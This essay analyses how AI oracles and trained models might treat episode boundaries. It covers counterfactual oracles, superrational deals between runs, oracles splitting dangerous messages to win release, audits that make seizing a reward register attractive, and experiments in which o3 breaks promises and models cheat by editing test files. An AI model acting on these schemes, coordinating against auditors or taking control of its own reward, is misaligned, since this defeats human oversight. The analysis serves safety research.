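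Suppose that each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of staying hidden. An honest hidden answer earns 0.6, and adding the description lowers its grade to 0.5. The new system gives 1 to an oracle that took part and 0 to one that did not. When A's answer stays hidden, A can expect:

| | B answers honestly | B adds the description |
|---|---|---|
| A answers honestly | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A adds the description | 0.5 | 0.95 |

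Two oracles that expect to make the same choice prefer 0.95 to 0.6. Unlike in the button example, causal reasoning doesn't protect against cooperation here. If B adds the description, A does better by adding one too, purely because of what this causes the new system to do. With these numbers, a causal oracle adds a description once it thinks B is more than about 10% likely to add one.

This is why Armstrong thinks it isn't enough to build an oracle that uses causal decision theory. Its designers may not control the other oracle, which could use functional decision theory and commit to adding the description. If the causal oracle can predict this from the other's code, it will add the description too.

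Armstrong does not claim that oracles would do this automatically, since whether they do depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the operators' precautions. The plan also needs people to build a powerful system from an oracle's instructions before the hidden answer is graded. That is much harder with a same-day share price forecast than with a question that takes ten years to resolve.

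Counterfactual oracles can undermine each other without making any deal. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but knows that people will read the other's. Suppose that the price would be 80 if nobody published a forecast, and 50 + 0.5x if people read a forecast of x. The two forecasts, a and b, then have to satisfy

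a = 50 + 0.5b and b = 50 + 0.5a,

so both are 100. The operators wanted a forecast free of the oracles' influence, which would be 80, but they get the self-fulfilling one. Hiding either forecast makes no difference because people still read the other.

### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe one

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A single far-sighted oracle could split a dangerous 10-bit message across two safe 5-bit answers, and two separate oracles can do the same. If a question needs a 10-bit answer and the designers ask a different oracle for each half, each could supply half of a message that persuades people to release both oracles.

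If the second oracle sees the first one's answer, and neither gets its reward until both have answered, ordinary causal reasoning is enough for them to cooperate. The second oracle gains by completing a dangerous message that the first has begun, and the first begins one because it can foresee this.

Cooperation is harder, but still possible, when both oracles answer at once. Suppose that two honest halves earn each oracle 0.6, two dangerous halves lead to release and earn each 1, and mismatched halves earn nothing. If a causal oracle thinks the other will send its dangerous half with probability p, it expects p from sending its own dangerous half and 0.6(1 − p) from answering honestly, so it sends the dangerous half when p is above 0.375. Oracles that expect to choose alike compare 1 with 0.6, so they both send their dangerous halves.

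Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to run the first oracle, check its half of the answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. Nothing the second oracle does can then benefit the first, so the first has no reason to begin a dangerous message. This requires a question whose parts can be checked separately. It is also slow, because operators who want a series of one-year forecasts would have to wait a year between questions.

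Settling rewards doesn't prevent the deal in the button example, because each run benefits from what its predecessor did and makes a sacrifice for its successor, so no run needs anything from the future. Even if Monday's reward is final before Tuesday's run begins, Monday's run may still distort its forecast because it expects that Friday's run did the same for it. To block this deal, the operators would have to stop Monday's answer from affecting Tuesday's question, which is difficult in a live market.

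### Designing an agent that refuses deals

Armstrong proposes an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first assumes that its decision procedure produces some default output, such as a blank answer, and works out how the other agents would respond. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and chooses its best answer by causal reasoning. In the two-oracle example, B has no reason to add the description if A's answer is blank, so B answers honestly. A's best reply is then to answer honestly too. In the button example, the oracle presses whatever its default is.

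The method works less well if B always adds the description, or deliberately adds it whenever it expects a blank answer. A would then treat B's behaviour as a fact about the world, and its best reply would be to cooperate. Armstrong therefore requires the oracle to recognise when another agent has committed itself in order to force a deal, or was built for that purpose. This is difficult because the other agent has strong reason to hide its history. The oracle is also slightly wrong about the world, because it assumes that others respond to its default answer when they may be predicting its real one.

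*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests a more general approach, which it calls "dumb decision theory". An agent that follows it would meet five requirements:

1. It always defects against copies of itself in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.
2. It tries to cheat on deals by pretending to be the kind of agent that accepts them and then breaking its side, and it can't commit itself in advance.
3. It always thinks it knows who it is, so it never reasons about which of several runs it might be.
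4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never creates one.

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth requirements and possibly the third. According to the essay, it fails the fifth because it does worse than functional decision theory in many situations, so an agent using it would choose to rewrite itself.

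That argument is weaker for an agent that cares only about its current episode. If Monday's run rewrote the oracle to refrain from pressing the button, later runs would benefit, but Monday's run would gain nothing. It has a reason to rewrite itself only if doing so benefits it before its own episode ends, for instance if another oracle will inspect its code and respond that afternoon. A commenter on the essay has a different worry about the fifth requirement. If an agent reasons for long enough, the commenter argues, long-term values seem likely to prevail.

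Another commenter felt "a sense of doom" about relying on AI systems that are more capable than people in many ways but deliberately limited in others. Someone replied that such an agent need not see itself as limited, since from its point of view agents that make these deals give up reward for nothing. They conceded, though, that agents making the deals would earn more reward in the situations that actually arise. In a separate comment, someone suggested that ensuring an AI reasons this way may be about as hard as aligning it.

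A later proposal, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, modifies causal decision theory so that the agent assumes its action has no effect on other agents' decisions or its own future ones. This prevents cooperation in the two-oracle example. A causal oracle cooperates because the new system would reward it for doing so, but an LCDT oracle believes that the system will decide the same way whatever it answers, so it has no reason to add the description. For the same reason, it would not complete a dangerous message to persuade people to release it.

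LCDT would severely limit a general assistant. An LCDT agent would see no point in asking someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe the request could affect what the person does. If its reward depended on a human's approval, it would be indifferent between all its answers. But an oracle that predicts share prices and is graded by an automatic program could still do its job.

The method also depends on the agent's model correctly labelling which parts of the world are agents. If the model represents a trader as interacting neurons, without labelling any part as an agent, the oracle can again plan to manipulate the trader.

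### Does training favour defection?

Designers may not need a special decision theory if ordinary training already teaches agents to refuse these deals. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training rewards defection in prisoner's dilemmas and counterfactual muggings if the agent encounters similar situations in training. In the earlier derivation for REINFORCE, a benefit from a previous run cancels out of the average update.

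The same thing happens between copies that act simultaneously. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 10, and that both copies cooperate with probability p. If they draw their actions independently, the average update is −p(1 − p), which makes cooperation less likely. But if the copies share their random numbers, they always act alike, so each gets 9 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects. The average update is then 9p(1 − p), which makes cooperation more likely. Policy gradients therefore favour defection only if the copies' actions are independent during training. Operators who reused a random seed for parallel runs with identical inputs could accidentally train the copies to cooperate.

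Experiments with language models support the basic argument. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by having each play against itself. They used a variant of GRPO, a method related to REINFORCE that compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts. In all three games, the models ended up playing greedily, even when they started out fairly cooperative.

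In one game, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Each player has a different half of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they exchange messages first. Their combined score is highest when they are honest and give all the coins to the player who values them more. Models trained only on their own rewards learned to report their information honestly and then demand every coin. They earned 27.5 points per round on average, compared with 49.9 for models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The models trained on their own rewards were copies of the same model, so having a nearly identical partner did not lead them to cooperate.

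But the result depends on which partners an agent meets in training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate, including under a standard policy-gradient method. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents who they were playing, the agents learned to defect.

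Weis and colleagues traced this cooperation to a series of steps. An agent that meets varied partners learns to work out what its partner is doing and adapt within the game. A partner can then extort it by behaving in ways that push it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and training then reinforces the cooperative behaviour.

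This weakens the claim that policy gradients favour defection in general, but it doesn't show that separate episodes would cooperate. Weis and colleagues' agents played within one episode, where each could see and respond to the other's moves. Runs that never interact can't influence each other this way. The experiment is more relevant to an oracle whose episode includes a long exchange with another AI system than to the Monday oracle, which gives one answer.

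An agent that refuses deals requiring a large sacrifice may still accept deals requiring a very small one. Redwood Research considers actions that help an AI take control of its reward system in the hope that whoever ends up in control will reward them. Once in control, an agent that reasons causally gains nothing by rewarding its helpers. In theory, reinforcement learning selects for agents like this, so potential helpers should not expect a reward. But an agent that controlled the reward system would give up very little by rewarding them, so even a slight regard for its helpers could be enough. Training that punishes an agent for giving up a whole point may do little to remove a habit of making much smaller sacrifices.

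Redwood Research also notes a free-rider problem, since each helper risks getting caught but might receive the reward whether or not it helped. Suppose this risk lowers a helping run's expected reward by 0.05, its help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and success would raise its reward by 0.4. A run acting alone expects to gain only 0.004 from the higher chance of success, which is less than the 0.05 it would lose, so it doesn't help. But if 50 runs expect to choose alike, helping raises the chance by 50 points in total, and each expects to gain 0.2. Superrational reasoning would therefore remove one of the main obstacles to a conspiracy among many runs.

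### Agents that predict themselves

Recent theory suggests that some very capable learners would reason this way. BoMAI predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but treats the choice of action as separate from those predictions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study idealised agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each describing both the agent and its environment. Whenever it acts, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, just as it does after a new observation.

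To see how this leads to cooperation, suppose that a run facing the button considers two universes equally likely. In one, runs like it refrain 90% of the time, and in the other, they press 90% of the time. If it considers refraining, the first universe becomes 90% likely, and the chance that its predecessor refrained rises from 50% to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

If it considers pressing, that chance falls to 18%. It expects −1.8 from refraining and −7.2 from pressing, so it refrains. A causal agent with the same beliefs would leave the chance at 50% in both cases. It would expect −5 from refraining and −4 from pressing, so it would press.

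Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, even though defection is the rational choice in classical game theory. They also argue that an agent has grounds to expect other agents to be similar to it. Their most general agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same description serves for both.

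These agents are mathematical ideals, and their cooperation depends partly on Meulemans and colleagues' choice to make them plan evidentially. An agent that predicts itself could instead plan causally, by updating its beliefs only on what it observes and not on what it does. The researchers chose evidential planning partly because it allows new ways to cooperate. Their other reason is more relevant to real systems. Models trained to predict text or events learn conditional probabilities, which fit evidential reasoning more naturally than causal reasoning. An oracle that planned by using such a model to predict what usually follows each answer might therefore reason evidentially, even if nobody intended it to.

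In the example with two universes, the effect also weakens as the run learns. Suppose the run has seen hundreds of earlier choices and is almost certain that runs like it refrain 90% of the time. Its own choice then hardly changes its beliefs, so it expects 0 from pressing and −1 from refraining, and it presses. Cooperation would survive only if the run still took seriously the possibility that it is in a universe where it and its predecessor must choose identically. Operators who erase an oracle's memory to keep its episodes separate may therefore preserve the uncertainty that lets the episodes cooperate.

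## How should logged transcripts and later grading count?

Clearing an oracle's memory leaves other people's records of the oracle intact. Suppose the grading program gives Monday's answer a reward of 1 at 17:00. On Thursday an auditor reads the transcript, concludes that the forecast moved the market, and lowers the stored reward to 0.2. In November the developers train the oracle on old transcripts, including Monday's.

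"The reward of this episode" could then mean the 1, the 0.2 or whatever number the November update uses. If the episode is the original run, it ended on Monday and the auditor's conclusion doesn't count. If it lasts until the grading is final, the oracle's reward for its Monday answer depends on that conclusion. If the episode is the weight update, the reward depends on events up to November. The oracle stops running on Monday evening in all three cases, but it can still choose its answer based on what it expects to happen on Thursday or in November.

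### A reward only for answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer, depends on exactly when grading happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a simpler design, in which the operators always switch the oracle off before anyone sees its answer. That oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers, but it also has no reason to answer correctly, so they add an occasional reward.

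With a small probability, a system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Call this event E, or erasure, and let I(E) be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without an erasure, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and then people read the answer. With an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays a reward. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

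R = I(E) × S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)², where o is the forecaster's answer. If F is equally likely to be 90 or 110, answering 100 gives an expected score of −100, and answering 90 gives −200.

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of E multiplied by the expected score given E. Its answer doesn't affect the probability of erasure, so it maximises the expected score given E, and its best answer is

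o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. When E happens, the answer can't influence F through its readers, because it has none. A self-fulfilling forecast therefore gains the oracle nothing in the only cases that pay.

The scoring rule matters if the oracle can influence the random draw. The oracle receives 0 when people read its answer. Under −(F − o)², a graded answer earns at most 0, so the oracle would have an incentive to get its answer read. A rule with positive scores would give it an incentive to get the answer erased.

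A similar reward would suit the Monday oracle, which has to name a company. The oracle could also state the probability p that this company's shares will rise most. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of scoring rules for such questions, and under one of them, honestly reporting p has an expected score of p². Naming a company with a 40% chance then has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.0625 for a company with a 25% chance, so the oracle names the company with the highest chance and reports that chance honestly.

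The operators still have to find out what happened when they didn't read the answer. For example, if they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment even after an erasure. Otherwise, the automatic system can't grade the answer, and the oracle has no incentive to answer that question well.

### Forecasts for 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company i made a baseline profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the company made 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 and a published forecast of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased and nobody saw it.

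The researchers plotted the error on hidden and published forecasts separately. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not, because the network was forecasting what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. If the network has learned that this baseline profit is b, publishing b leads to a profit of 1.3b, so the squared error is 0.09b², or about 19 on average across the 26 companies.

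A network that learned from published forecasts could eliminate this error by forecasting 1.75b, which comes true when people read it. For the company with a baseline of 6, it would forecast 10.5 and be exactly right. So the counterfactual oracle's remaining error is a sign that the design is working. However, the experiment shows only that a learner fits the cases it trains on. A network this simple couldn't plan to manipulate anyone, so the result is weak evidence about how a capable oracle would behave.

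### Asking again after an erasure

An erasure leaves the operators without an answer, so they may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Suppose the second oracle forecasts 6 for that company and people read the forecast, which raises the profit to 7.8. If the first oracle foresees this, its best answer is 7.8, because that is what the company earns when only the first answer stays hidden. The operators wanted the profit with both answers hidden, which is 6. The first oracle chooses its answer before it knows whether an erasure will happen, so it also answers 7.8 when people do read its answer.

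Other people's oracles can cause the same problem, as with the two semiconductor forecasts. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that the owners could avoid this by sharing a random number generator, so that all the answers disappear together. Competing companies would then have to agree to lose their forecasts at the same time.

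In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moves the erasures into the oracle's model of the world. The oracle plans as though people will always see a blank screen, finds the answer that best predicts what would then happen, and displays it on the real screen. The operators see every answer, and the oracle scores its answer inside the model, so its choice doesn't depend on a reward that arrives later.

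The oracle has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them as little information about the current question as a blank screen would. The second-oracle problem remains, because the people in the model might respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle.

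### Two end markers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle has two possible end markers, and the random draw determines which one applies.

| | People will read the answer | Nobody will read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | The score |
| When the episode ends | At shutdown, before anyone reads the answer | When the outcome is known and graded |
| What could change the reward after the oracle answers | Nothing, unless somebody grades the transcript later | The outcome, the data feed and the grading program |

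If the question is about a share price in three months, an erased episode stays open until then. Throughout that time, the oracle could gain from influencing the grading program, but its hidden answer can affect the program only if the isolation fails.

The more likely failure is in the other column. Suppose the operators keep the published forecasts, compare them with the outcomes at the end of the year, and train the oracle on the results. Those answers then earn a reward after all. Take the company with a baseline of 6, a one-in-ten chance of erasure, and a probability r that the operators later grade a published forecast. If the oracle foresees this and the score is −(F − o)², its best answer minimises

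0.1 × (6 − o)² + 0.9 × r × (4.2 − 0.4o)².

The second bracket is the gap between the published forecast, o, and the resulting profit, 4.2 + 0.6o. If the operators grade none of the published forecasts (r = 0), the best answer is 6. It rises to about 6.6 if they grade a tenth of them and 8.7 if they grade them all. Grading published forecasts would therefore restore the oracle's incentive to influence profits, even if the operators only meant to make it more accurate.

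### Choosing training episodes at random

Wei Dai translates the counterfactual oracle into ordinary machine learning. In this version, an erasure means the operators have selected the current episode for training. The oracle learns from labels that people or machines produce without seeing its answer, and this training continues throughout deployment. In the other episodes, people read and use the answer, and the oracle learns nothing. If an episode is defined as a weight update, a run whose answer people read belongs to no episode, although the oracle can't detect this when it answers.

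Paul Christiano describes the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The world may change afterwards, or the examples may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes labelling a random subset of the cases the system meets in deployment, and choosing each one only after the system has responded. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others.

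Christiano doubts that researchers would often need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose what to grade. A capable oracle might be an exception, because if it could predict the draw, it could choose to be honest only when the system was going to grade its answer.

The guarantee does not prevent rare failures. If the operators select 10% of episodes for training and the oracle gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand episodes, people read nine dangerous answers for every one that reaches training. Wei Dai also warns that the oracle might behave badly while it adjusts to a change in the world.

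Logging can also break the guarantee. If the operators read the transcripts first and then train on the ones that drew complaints, the oracle's answers affect which transcripts are used for training. An oracle that expects low scores on those transcripts then has an incentive to give forecasts that avoid complaints, whether or not the forecasts are right.

### Who will control the grading later?

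An erased question about a distant event stays ungraded for years, and somebody else may control the grading program by then. Wei Dai calls this danger "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". The oracle might predict that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will control its training signal, and give an answer that benefits that party at the expense of the oracle's users. Unlike the simulators discussed earlier, this party would exist in the oracle's future.

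Erasure might seem to prevent this, since a hidden answer can't help anyone. But the oracle chooses its answer before the draw, so people usually do read it. A hostile party could reward hidden answers of the kind that help it when people read them. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6 if the operators still control the grading and 0 if the hostile party does, while some other answer, X, earns 0 and 1. If h is the probability of hostile control by the time of grading, the oracle prefers X when

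h > 0.6 × (1 − h),

or h above 37.5%. That probability is negligible for a closing price on the same day, but perhaps not for a question that takes twenty years to resolve.

As with the conspiracy among many runs, the hostile party no longer needs the AI's help by the time it could reward the AI, but giving the reward would take few resources. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research therefore expects whoever ends up in power to spend at least some resources on rewarding past behaviour. An AI could then act on the prospect of a reward from a future party that had never communicated with it. Redwood calls this plausible but quite uncertain. One defence it suggests is to train copies of an AI in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and to deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own function. Redwood hopes this copy will learn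 to respond only to incentives that the developers set.

Questions about a takeover are the hardest to protect, because the takeover itself would corrupt the grading. In its proposal for recursive forecasting, Redwood Research suggests asking mainly about events that should resolve well before any takeover, or about measurable warning signs, such as safety controls starting to fail. Measuring just before the takeover would not be enough, because whoever took control could reward or retrain the last forecaster shortly afterwards. The gap between the measurement and the takeover should be at least as long as the period over which the forecaster cares about reward.

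### Rewards revised after the fact

Developers might extend the episode by revising old rewards. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra considers training one neural network on many kinds of task with human feedback. Readers of the essay debated what would happen if developers later corrected that feedback, either because they discovered that the model had cheated or because they learned more about how well its plan had worked. Revision need not slow training down, because developers can give a provisional reward at once and adjust it as information comes in. Revising rewards would also help the model learn to plan further ahead.

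Suppose the first reward for an answer is r₀ and the developers revise it to r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. After each revision, they correct the weights by the difference between the new reward and the old one. If the weights change little in between, the total push is proportional to

r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ.

Because only the last revision counts, the incentivized episode lasts until the developers stop revising, even if the designers call each five-minute task an episode.

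This has an advantage, because an oracle that expects a careful audit on Thursday has less reason to fool the grader on Monday. But an oracle that values the number in the reward register then also has an interest in who controls that register on Thursday. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6, and the oracle can choose between two schemes:

- It can quietly overwrite the register. This works 90% of the time, but auditors have a 50% chance of noticing and changing the reward to 0.
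- It can take lasting control of the register and lock the auditors out. This works 65% of the time.

If the reward is final at 17:00, the quiet scheme is worth 0.9 and the takeover 0.65, so the oracle chooses the quiet scheme. If the auditors can revise the reward later, the quiet scheme is worth only 0.45, less than an honest answer, while the takeover is still worth 0.65. The audit therefore deters the quiet scheme but leads the oracle to prefer the takeover. Better security could make the takeover unattractive, but it would have to last as long as the reward could be revised.

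One objection in the debate was that all this assumes the model wants reward. A model that had learned to value not hurting people would gain nothing by editing its old scores. The reply was that delayed corrections still favour whatever motives lead to a high final reward, including a concern for long-run results. Both points are reasonable. Late revision removes one of the pressures that might have kept a model's concerns short-term, though it doesn't make the model want reward.

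### Several episodes in one transcript

If an episode is the set of actions that share a reward, one transcript can contain several episodes. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that learns to confess to cheating. The confession earns its own reward, so it is a separate episode from the work it describes, even though it appears just below that work.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, after giving its main answer, the model receives a new instruction to list what the answer was supposed to achieve, say whether it did, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only this report, and nothing the model admits can change the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues compare it to an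 anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. They expect confessions to be honest mainly because telling the truth is easier than making up an elaborate lie.

Early results are encouraging. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that faked the required counts by adding wrong numbers to its sentences, then admitted the failure in its confession. In 4.4% of stress-test cases, the model broke a rule and then hid it. During training, its confessions became more accurate even as its main answers got better at tricking a weak judge.

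These results don't show whether the model treats the confession as a separate episode. Suppose a cheating answer earns 1, and a later report on that answer earns 1 if it is honest and 0.4 if it is evasive. A model that counts only the report's reward would confess, and so would one that counts the reward for the whole transcript, because 1 + 1 is more than 1 + 0.4.

The two models would differ if the developers began using confessions to take back rewards for cheating. The transcript's total would then fall to 1 for honesty but stay at 1.4 for evasion. The model that counts the whole transcript would become evasive, and the one that counts only the report would still confess. Promising not to punish admissions therefore protects honesty in both models, but only if the developers keep the promise when they regrade old transcripts.

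The learning algorithm also has to keep the two rewards separate. If the answer's return included the confession's reward, training would favour answers that are easy to confess accurately, and blatant cheating might be easier to describe than an honest attempt with a subtle mistake.

### One run, many updates

Developers also reuse stored transcripts to save the time and money of producing new data, so one run can cause many weight updates. If training uses a transcript n times, its total effect on the weights is roughly proportional to n times the reward. This ignores the corrections that algorithms make for changes in the policy since the run.

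Training on each transcript n times has little effect on the oracle's incentives if n is the same for every transcript. But n may depend on the answer, for instance if developers replay the transcripts that surprise them most. Suppose an ordinary forecast earns 0.6 and gets one update, while a strange one earns 0.4 and gets five. If the push toward each answer is its reward times its number of updates, the pushes are 0.6 and 2, so training would favour strange answers even though they score worse. If the algorithm first subtracts an expected reward of 0.5, the pushes become 0.1 and −0.5, and replay discourages strange answers instead. Weighting each update by 1/n removes the distortion in both cases.

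If each weight update is an episode, Monday's run could belong to five episodes, and an oracle that added up the rewards from all of them would try to write a transcript that people would want to reuse. However, replaying a transcript does not make the oracle choose again, because the algorithm only reads an answer the oracle has already given. A log creates the self-locating uncertainty described earlier only if someone uses it to start another run, for example by restarting a copy on Monday's input, because that copy does choose again.

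### When should the reward become final?

Operators who want to limit how much the oracle optimizes for future outcomes could finalize its reward at shutdown. MONA comes close to this because its overseer judges each action when the agent takes it.

| When the reward becomes final | What it can measure | How long the oracle gains from influencing it |
|---|---|---|
| At shutdown | How good the answer looks | Until shutdown |
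| On a fixed date after the outcome | Whether the answer was right | Until that date |
| Never | Whatever anyone later discovers | Indefinitely |

Setting the reward before the outcome is known can make answers worse. Redwood's proposal for recursive forecasting describes a hypothetical model, Requiem, that makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. In training, its reward for those forecasts depended on actual outcomes, but a reward model scored longer-range forecasts immediately. When users ask about an election three months away, Requiem gives reasoning that is more polished than usual but less accurate. It could have made a better forecast, but training had rewarded it for looking convincing on such questions. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research, where people may be unable to check the quality of the work soon after it is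 finished.

Redwood's chain of short forecasts, described earlier, is a compromise, but mistakes can build up along it. Suppose the model adds two percentage points to the forecast it expects to give next in August and again in September, then adds two points to its honest estimate in October. The August forecast is then six points too high. Redwood expects training to correct such a bias, since each biased forecast produces an error that training can penalise. The developers also have to keep control of the reward until the last step, and the model has to believe they will grade it as they have described.

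Operators can also learn from an old transcript without changing its reward. If Thursday's auditor finds that Monday's forecast manipulated the market, the operators could leave Monday's reward at 1 and write new training questions on which the same trick scores badly by the end of the day. The correction would still reach the weights without extending Monday's episode to Thursday. This works only if the oracle expects the operators to leave old rewards alone, which it has some reason to doubt if it knows they keep every transcript.

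Deleting the transcripts would make that expectation more credible. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen suggests that developers might not keep the records of an AI that monitors other AIs, so that nobody could later train on those runs. If the monitor missed something, the developers could run it again in the same situation and train on the new response. However, Mallen is unsure how the monitor would weigh other, more expensive ways of rewarding it later. Auditors would also lose the evidence of what the original run did, and if that run produced a market forecast, this evidence may be the only way to discover that the forecast manipulated anyone.

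## Which boundary do trained language models act on?

An oracle that ignores any reward after 17:00 on Monday behaves differently from one that counts the reward of every run of its weights. Evidence about which one trained language models resemble first appeared in 2026. Most of it shows that models pursue what they think a grader rewards, and much less of it addresses whose reward they pursue or for how long.

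### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believe. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

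Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to determine which boundary it acts on. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they took such actions without writing about the grader. Another method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

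The researchers instead trained copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks describing what various parties prefer. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no such behaviour to imitate.

A single new belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers always set the grader against another party. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f and the other party prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

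(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The features were three programming style choices with no right answer. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law.

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it scored the grader slightly higher than users, even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the absolute scores less trustworthy than the changes between versions of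 one model.

They then tested four snapshots of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the earliest snapshot to the latest, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The size of the rise varied, and the evidence was mixed on some sets of tasks.

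In the honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader favored.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
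|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

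The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Models did not always recall the implanted beliefs while working, so a small gap could reflect poor recall rather than indifference to the grader. The documents also changed more than the intended belief. In the early snapshot, both versions broke the promise much less often than the original model, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. This can't explain the difference between 87% and 9%, because both versions' documents discussed honesty.

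### Sensitivity to a grader and concern for an episode

Højmark and colleagues' results fit several accounts of which episode a model cares about, something they did not set out to measure. A model that thinks the grader rewards finishing breaks the promise whether it wants reward for this run, wants reward for every run of its weights, or wants something else and pleases graders so that training doesn't change its goals. Højmark and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

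The choice between one point for this run and ten for another would separate some of these motives:

| What the model wants | Breaks the promise to please the grader? | Gives up 1 point so that another run gets 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for this run | Yes | No, unless it reasons superrationally |
| Reward for all its runs | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for all its runs, hidden during training | Yes | Only when it thinks training can't respond |

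Researchers could test this directly with the same method by varying a different belief. They would teach one copy of a model that a high score on its task raises other runs' scores, and teach a second copy that it lowers them. If the second copy deliberately scored lower, it would be giving up its own reward to benefit other runs. A model that hides its motive would appear to care only about its own run's reward unless it also believed that training was over.

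In many settings, a model might also have no goal about reward, only habits that earned reward in training. For example, it could keep polishing weak work to look finished even when a user has asked for the opposite. Such habits have no episode boundary because they don't aim at anything. But habit alone doesn't explain o3's behaviour in the promise test, which followed its beliefs. Researchers still disagree about how much misbehaviour in everyday use is habit.

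### The run, the weights or the name

A 2026 online essay compares on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seeking and discusses which training is more likely to produce. Its arguments are mostly conjecture about how training works.

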